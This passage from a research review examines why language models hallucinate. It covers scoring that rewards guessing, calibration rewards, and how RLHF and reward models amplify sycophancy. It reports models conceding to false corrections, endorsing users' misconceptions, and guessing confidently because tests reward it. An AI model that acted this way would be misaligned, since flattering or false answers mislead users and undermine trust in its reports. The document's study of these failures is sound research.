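Compliance generally rose when Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons and fell when they suppressed them. But in the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy first rose and then fell as the scaling factor increased. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy requests even when that means giving a false or unsafe answer, and that hallucination is one form of it.

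The tests don't establish this, though it would fit the satisfaction explanation well. In the misleading-context test, the model is told to answer from the supplied passage, so following the passage is not clearly a fault. None of the four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong.

A follow-up, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), did measure that in three models, with 200 new questions in each subject area. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The follow-up treats H-Neurons as markers of hallucination that are not enough to control it. The neurons may still influence compliance, as Gao and colleagues found, without causing ordinary factual errors. The evidence that one set of neurons lies behind different kinds of hallucination is also incomplete. As *Hallucination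 Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues tested whether their classifier worked on other datasets but never checked whether they would find the same neurons using those datasets.

Training on approval did not create these neurons, which is a further problem for the satisfaction explanation. When Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the finished models to the corresponding base models, the classifiers still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in all six. In most of the models, post-training had also changed these neurons less than it changed the average neuron.

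"Compliance" is an odd word for what these neurons do in a base model, which has no user to comply with. They may reflect a more general tendency to produce whatever kind of text fits the prompt, such as an answer after a question. Post-training could still strengthen that tendency by changing the signals that reach the neurons, even if it hardly changes the neurons themselves.

### Facts a model has but doesn't use

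Sometimes a model could clearly have given a better answer than it did. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) examined 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a user's false correction. The model gave the right answer in 16 cases with the conversation still in its context, and in 42 when a neutral history replaced the conversation. But a model can also fail to use information it has learned when no user has expressed an opinion.

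Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that broadly fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. Their illustrative example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. A model may still choose Einstein because his name so often occurs with the theory. To check whether the model knew the deciding fact, they also asked about it separately for each scientist.

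They tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, each with less and more reasoning before answering. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. With less reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 23.9% of the questions, and in about 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. With more reasoning, its error rate fell to 6.2%. When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

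Missing knowledge can't explain most of Claude's errors in the setting with less reasoning, and training to satisfy users is an unlikely explanation because both options are equally definite answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent associations in the training text override the deciding fact. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a bias toward famous people can't alone explain the errors. The researchers couldn't inspect the commercial models or their training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural. They also limit it to this kind of error, which excludes answers invented where knowledge is missing.

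Three methods that looked for signs of error in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity distinguished right from wrong answers only 57% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. Better methods might find a clearer signal. But on this evidence, a model can have the relevant facts, give the wrong answer and show little internal sign of doubt, so proof that it had the facts doesn't show that it registered any uncertainty.

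## How test scoring rewards guessing

Even a model with a usable internal sign of doubt may answer confidently if guessing has been rewarded more than abstaining. According to the test-scoring explanation, guessing is rewarded more because of how developers score tests.

In OpenAI's post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Each response counts as right, wrong or an abstention. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right and as few wrong as possible, but producing a single ranking requires weighing those two aims against each other. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

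| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right | 99% | 33% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini wins on accuracy and loses on every measure that treats an error as worse than an abstention. It answered 51 more questions in every 100 than the GPT-5 model did, but got only two more right. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per error would put the GPT-5 model ahead.

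The newer model is still not very reliable. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 26 of those wrong. With a penalty of one point per error, both models would have done better to say "I don't know" every time and score zero.

The two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI's post doesn't explain which change in training made the newer one abstain more, so the figures can't establish that test scoring caused o4-mini's guesses. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked o4-mini, which gave almost three times as many false answers.

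### Why a guess never loses

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score however small p is. OpenAI's example is a birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about ten points more than one that admits it doesn't know.

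Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test-taker knows the marking is all or nothing, abstaining is never its best response, whatever it believes about the right answer. They call the proof trivial. If model A always signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, B will score higher on these tests.

The marking also favours specific answers over vague ones. "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it earns nothing on a test that requires a date, while "30 September" might earn a point. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing conclusive.

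Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair real software so that it passes a set of checks. Four of the ten use a language model as the marker, which may occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

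Ten tests are a small sample, and the criticism is much stronger for tests of knowledge than for some others. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model has followed instructions about its output, so there is often no fact for the model to be unsure about.

A score can't change a model by itself, and OpenAI's post accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument also depends on developers wanting to do well on leaderboards and therefore building models that guess. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it without testing it experimentally, for example by training copies of the same model towards tests with different marking schemes and comparing how often they hallucinate.

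### Answering only above a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes t the break-even point. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

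p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The model should answer if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

If the target t is 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 0 gives ordinary marking with no penalty. The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which looks like a mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.

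Exams have long penalized wrong answers. India's JEE, NEET and GATE use or have used such penalties, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used them in hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the usual practice.

One change is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single model can be best for every penalty. The last two rows of the SimpleQA table have this fault, since they apply a penalty afterwards to models that weren't told about it. If each question states its confidence target, t, one model can do well at all of them by answering more often when t is low and abstaining more often when t is high. Testers can check this by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers.

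The other change is to add the targets to the tests that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with the habit of starting every reply with "Certainly". One extra test could end that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on every test with all-or-nothing marking, and there are hundreds of those, so one more hallucination test would have little effect.

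The proposal has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues concede. The targets are somewhat arbitrary, since the right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do to a particular user. The marking also treats all errors alike, so a date that is one day out loses as many marks as an invented biography. A model can only follow the instruction if it can estimate p reasonably well, and the weak and sometimes misleading signals researchers have found inside models suggest this will often be hard.

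### The same incentive during training

Developers also use all-or-nothing marking to train models, which shapes their behaviour more directly than a leaderboard does. Reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, learn partly from questions with known answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

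A common version of this training samples several responses to the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong guesses, one is a lucky guess and one is "I don't know". The lucky guess gets a reward of 1 and becomes more likely. The other seven, including "I don't know", get 0 and become less likely. Because "I don't know" can never score above average, this reward never reinforces it.

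Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried a different reward. Their model gives an answer together with its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

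If a model gives an answer with probability p of being right and states that probability as q, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A model can't raise its score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence. That answer would be perfectly calibrated, but it scores exactly 0, while a real attempt averages p², which is never less than 0. Not every measure of calibration has this property. If the penalty were the logarithmic score, another common choice, an answer with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19, so the absurd answer would score higher.

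Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones in the original dataset. The researchers removed neither, one or both of the useful paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, so the model often had too little information. They trained one copy of the model with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and another with the calibration reward. They then tested both on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

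Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. An error of 0.37 means the two differ by 37 percentage points on average.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
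| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it produced less than half the calibration error of the right-or-wrong reward. After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

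The ordinary reward only modestly worsened the calibration of a base model that was already badly overconfident. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA and rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other datasets.

The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the other copy never practised stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge that copy's answers, the calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. These errors are close to those with the new reward, but using a separate judge requires running two models.

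The calibration reward does not train a model to abstain. Even a wild guess has a positive expected reward, p², so the best response to a question about a stranger's birthday is still to name a date and say it has about a 0.3% chance of being right. The user will see that date, which is almost certainly false, unless the developer hides low-confidence answers. The experiment therefore shows that a different reward can make a model report its confidence more accurately, which is a smaller achievement than making it stop guessing.

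Training models to reason doesn't always make them guess more. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, it reported that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that they may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know the answer. But o4-mini, which also reasons before it answers, declined to answer only 1% of the questions, so other details of the training must also matter.

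### A public test with a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

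In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The main result is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which runs from −100 to 100. An incorrect answer lowers the score by as much as a correct one raises it, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

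The test's hallucination rate is a separate figure:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of the model's answers are false.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

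- **Net score:** Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- **Accuracy:** Claude Fable 5.1 with 68%.
- **Lowest hallucination rate:** Gemini 4 Argon with 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly but came only third on net score. It got 68% right and its net score was 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. Dividing that by the 32% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. By similar arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Accuracy alone would rank Fable well ahead of Carbon, but the penalty for wrong answers reverses their order, as it did for the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

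A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate, and learning more can raise it. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly, gets 22 wrong and declines 10. If it then learns the answers to 5 of the questions it declined, it still gives 22 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 69% (22/32) to 81% (22/27).

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. On a later run of the original test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is probably partly due to caution too. Its net score was not among the top three, so with so few errors, it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. Someone choosing a model would want to know its accuracy and the share of all questions it answered wrongly, along with the rate.

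Artificial Analysis has also done part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for by building the penalty into a leaderboard that developers watch. Its general ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. The second weight is modest, but models now lose points for wrong guesses. Scores have risen from barely above zero in November 2025 to 54 on a harder set of questions a year later. The penalty may have encouraged this, though more knowledgeable models would have scored better anyway.

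### Does anyone have to be pleased?

Training can reward guessing even when no user judges the answers. In the HotpotQA experiment, the reward came from a program that checked whether the model's answer matched the reference text, not from raters or a reward model. The trained model's stated confidence still bore no relation to whether it was right, and changing the reward formula made that confidence a better guide to correctness.

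This makes it harder to attribute every confident false answer to training for user approval, but it doesn't rule that cause out. Commercial chatbots go through both kinds of training, and both could encourage guessing. The satisfaction explanation predicts that more careful raters would reduce guessing, while the test-scoring explanation predicts that penalizing errors would. Damani and colleagues tested something close to the second prediction, but only on one small model.

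One objection to Kalai and colleagues is that users may grade chatbots much as these tests do. Someone who asks for a date and is told "I don't know" gets nothing useful. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, and a chatbot that did so in ordinary use might lose customers to one that always answered. That would give developers a commercial reason to prefer guessing even if every leaderboard penalized wrong answers.

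The paper by Kalai and colleagues contains a small piece of evidence for the explanation that models are trained to satisfy users. Of the ten tests they examine, only WildBench doesn't use all-or-nothing marking. It consists of requests from real users, and a language model rates the replies from 1 to 10 for general quality. From the wording of the marking guide, they conclude that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply that contains a hallucination. Because the guide is meant to reward helpfulness, its scores are closer to a user's approval than those based on an answer key. But they inferred their conclusion from the guide rather than measuring it, and the scores come from a model rather than from users. They also note that precise statements of doubt can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", but they don't test how people react to such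 replies.

Some model releases offer some evidence against this. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy and abstained far more often. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Leaderboards and the fear of disappointing users did not prevent these releases. But people don't usually quiz chatbots on obscure facts, and a user who rarely asks such questions would rarely see the model decline to answer.

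## Whether people and reward models prefer false answers

When people compare two answers, they can reward anything they like, such as a confident tone or agreement with their own opinion, whereas grading against an answer key rewards only a match with the reference answer. The explanation that models are trained to satisfy users starts with the claims that people sometimes prefer the false answer in these comparisons and that the reward model learns to give it the higher score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested both claims in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and much later work builds on or disputes their results.

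The team, based at Anthropic, first measured sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Every assistant could name the poets of 15 famous poems, but when a user credited a poem to someone else, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis.

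The poem test fits the fourth claim of the satisfaction explanation, since the models had the right answer and still gave a false one. But these assistants had all gone through several kinds of training, so the test can't show that human preferences caused the false answers.

### What people's choices reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues turned to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. The researchers then fitted a weight α to each feature in the formula

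chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))).

The formula predicted people's choices on 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was correct about 72% of the time.

Each weight estimates the effect of one feature when the others are equal. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone predicted people's choices better than agreement did. This matters for hallucination because an answer can sound authoritative even when the user has no opinion to agree with.

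Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. To account for this, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table compares the answers people chose with those they didn't choose.

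| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this preference is harmless, as when people favor agreement with valid factual claims, where the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the result depends heavily on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to do. These gaps are raw, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was better in some other way. The formula with 23 features tries to allow for this.

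People sometimes reward agreement with a false claim, but their general preference for it is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even harmless preferences can cause problems. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly, even when a user is wrong.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference for false answers directly, with 266 misconceptions such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply:

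- **Bare correction:** a short sentence written by a person, such as "I don't think that's right."
- **Explained correction:** a paragraph on why the user is wrong.
- **Sycophantic reply:** a paragraph that argues persuasively for the misconception.

A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote the paragraphs. For the sycophantic ones, the researchers told the model to deceive people, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

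The researchers then scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic reply scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but in the hardest of eight difficulty groups the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

In the human test, five crowdworkers compared each explained correction with the sycophantic reply, giving 1,330 judgements. They were not allowed to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

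The 45% figure is weaker than it looks. It represents about 15 of the 33 statements in the hardest group. The researchers rated difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each statement was to be true, and the hardest group includes "the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing", which is not clearly false. The 95% figure comes from comparing a full-paragraph false answer with a single-sentence true one, so the reward model may have preferred the false answer for its detail.

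The sycophantic replies were also the best of thousands of deliberate attempts to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that people and a reward model can prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth, but it doesn't measure how often they do so with the ordinary answers that raters see during training.

### Selecting answers by their score

If a reward model sometimes scores falsehoods too highly, choosing answers by their score might make a chatbot less truthful. Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for answers the reward model scores highly.

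Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: giving in to a suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake. But the chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model chose when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant feedback towards what the user wanted to hear. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how developers use it.

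The researchers also applied best-of-N to a model instructed to argue for the misconceptions. On the hardest ones, with 4,096 attempts each, the answer the reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

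Selection still made this model more truthful than it was to begin with, even though the reward model was a poor judge on hard topics. Anthropic trained the reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a model's judgements of harmlessness, so its scores did not reflect human preferences alone.

### How training can amplify a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward increases agreement with false beliefs. With RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model ideally gives answer y with probability

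π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is that answer's reward, and β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into almost constant agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose the original model agrees with the belief 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual formula for reward models, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41β), which is 1.5^β, where β is how strongly training favors higher rewards. The trained model agrees 39% of the time if β is 1, 76% if β is 5 and 96% if β is 10. If 60% of raters preferred the correction instead, training with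 β at 5 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%.

Because real answers vary in quality, training increases agreement on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(β·r) is higher for the original model's agreeing answers than for its corrections, where r is the reward and β is the strength of training. With light training, comparing the average rewards is enough.

The effect of training depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often, so agreeing answers can win most comparisons without becoming more common. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are ordinary, and agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time. The tenth is so good that agreeing answers beat it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons overall. But if we set the reward of an ordinary correction at 0, an agreeing answer gets 0.41 and the excellent correction gets 5. Corrections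 therefore average 0.5, more than an agreeing answer gets, so light training makes the model agree less.

The effect also depends on how often the original model agrees with the false belief. If it never does, there is nothing to amplify. If it agrees 1% of the time, the 60% preference raises that to only about 7% with β at 5.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Under best-of-N, sycophancy increased with N on these prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

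This is good evidence for the second claim of the satisfaction explanation, although reward models favoured the truth on most prompts. The researchers produced the answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so that share could differ for answers a model gives without such instructions.

Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

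λ = (1/β) · ln(average of e^(β·r) for agreeing answers / average of e^(β·r) for corrections),

or zero if this is negative. In the 60% example it is 0.41, exactly the lead that raters gave to agreement, and the trained model then agrees 30% of the time, as it did before. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible while keeping agreement from rising. They did not train a model with it. It would also require a program that reliably detects agreement, and developers would need to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

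### Agreement before preference training

The penalty stops preference training from adding to sycophancy but doesn't remove the 30% already there. People have disputed for years whether real models agree with false claims before this stage. In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

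Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such disagreements come partly from how researchers measure sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's confidence, so they use multiple-choice questions to measure the suggestion's effect and the model's confidence separately. For example, a model might give the correct option an 80% probability and a wrong option 10%, a lead of ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.1. If the user then says that the wrong option is correct and the probabilities become 50% and 40%, the lead falls to 0.2. The suggestion has reduced the lead by 1.9 without changing the model's answer. The same reduction would have changed the answer of a model that started at 40% and 30%.

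They tested 13 versions of models from five families, each including a base model. The results differ for two kinds of sycophancy:

- **Deferring to a claim in the question:** every base model did this. Base models also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source.
- **Dropping an answer when the user objects:** base models largely kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model.

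Even the second kind can occur without preference training. Two of the families include a post-trained version that developers had trained only on sample conversations, before using any preferences. When the user's objection named another option, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

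Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 model versions from 30 lines of development, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining. Most of the questions concern moral judgements, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every version started from the same one. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

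In most model families, models already gave in to disagreement before post-training began. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the effect of disagreement rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when developers added text containing instructions to the pretraining data. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until the model was trained on sample conversations, then rose from 10 to 27 points. Base models therefore differ, which may also help explain why nostalgebraist got different results from Perez and colleagues. Later training changed the effect by a median of 11 points, raising it in some families and lowering it in others.

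Base models gave way to objections more in Huang and Cai's study than in Yao and colleagues'. The planted verdicts may account for this, since a model may defend an answer less firmly if it didn't choose that answer itself. Huang and Cai's main measure also counts changes from a wrong verdict to a right one, so it measures yielding more than error.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked more closely at the preference stage in three fully open models. In one of their three tests, each model answers mathematical and medical questions, and a second model then generates counterarguments in four increasingly forceful forms. The table gives the rate at which each model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

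| Model | Base model | After sample conversations | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models were most sycophantic at the start on this test. On the other two tests, which measured agreement with opinions and flattering personal advice, scores instead rose during post-training, but most of the rise usually came before the preference stage. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came from training on tasks with checkable answers, which involves no human approval.

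Preference training may still have had an indirect influence. Developers often use larger commercial models to write sample conversations, and those models have been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't trace this influence. They also found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. This agrees with the HH-RLHF finding, though the effect on finished models was small.

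### Swapping the labels

If raters reward some false answers, developers can correct the comparisons before training on them. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this called F-DPO. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

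In the F-DPO paper's example, a rater comparing answers to a question about Australia's capital might choose a fluent sentence naming Sydney over the single word "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then make "Sydney" more likely. F-DPO first labels each answer as true or false. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, it swaps them. If both are true or both are false, it keeps the rater's choice.

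F-DPO also trains the model more strongly on pairs with one true and one false answer. Ordinary DPO measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the chosen answer, a quantity m, and has little further effect on a pair once m is large. For true-false pairs, F-DPO replaces m with m − λ, where λ is 100 in the main experiment, so the model must favour the true answer much more strongly before further training on that pair has little effect.

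The researchers started with about 80,000 comparisons made by people and models. They had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, added false answers written by a model, and ended up with 45,000 pairs. They then trained seven models that could already follow instructions. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
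|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, and F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. Chaduvula and colleagues also claim that F-DPO consistently improved on the starting models, but it made Gemma-2-2B worse.

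GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with a fixed answer key, give some reassurance that accuracy also improved. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, up from 50.0%.

The satisfaction explanation predicts the increases under ordinary DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute them to preferences for fluent, confident answers, but they didn't isolate that cause, and some of the original preferences came from models rather than people. Their training set also can't be used to measure how often people choose a false answer over a true one, because they added false answers and rebalanced the data.

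### When the user suggests nothing

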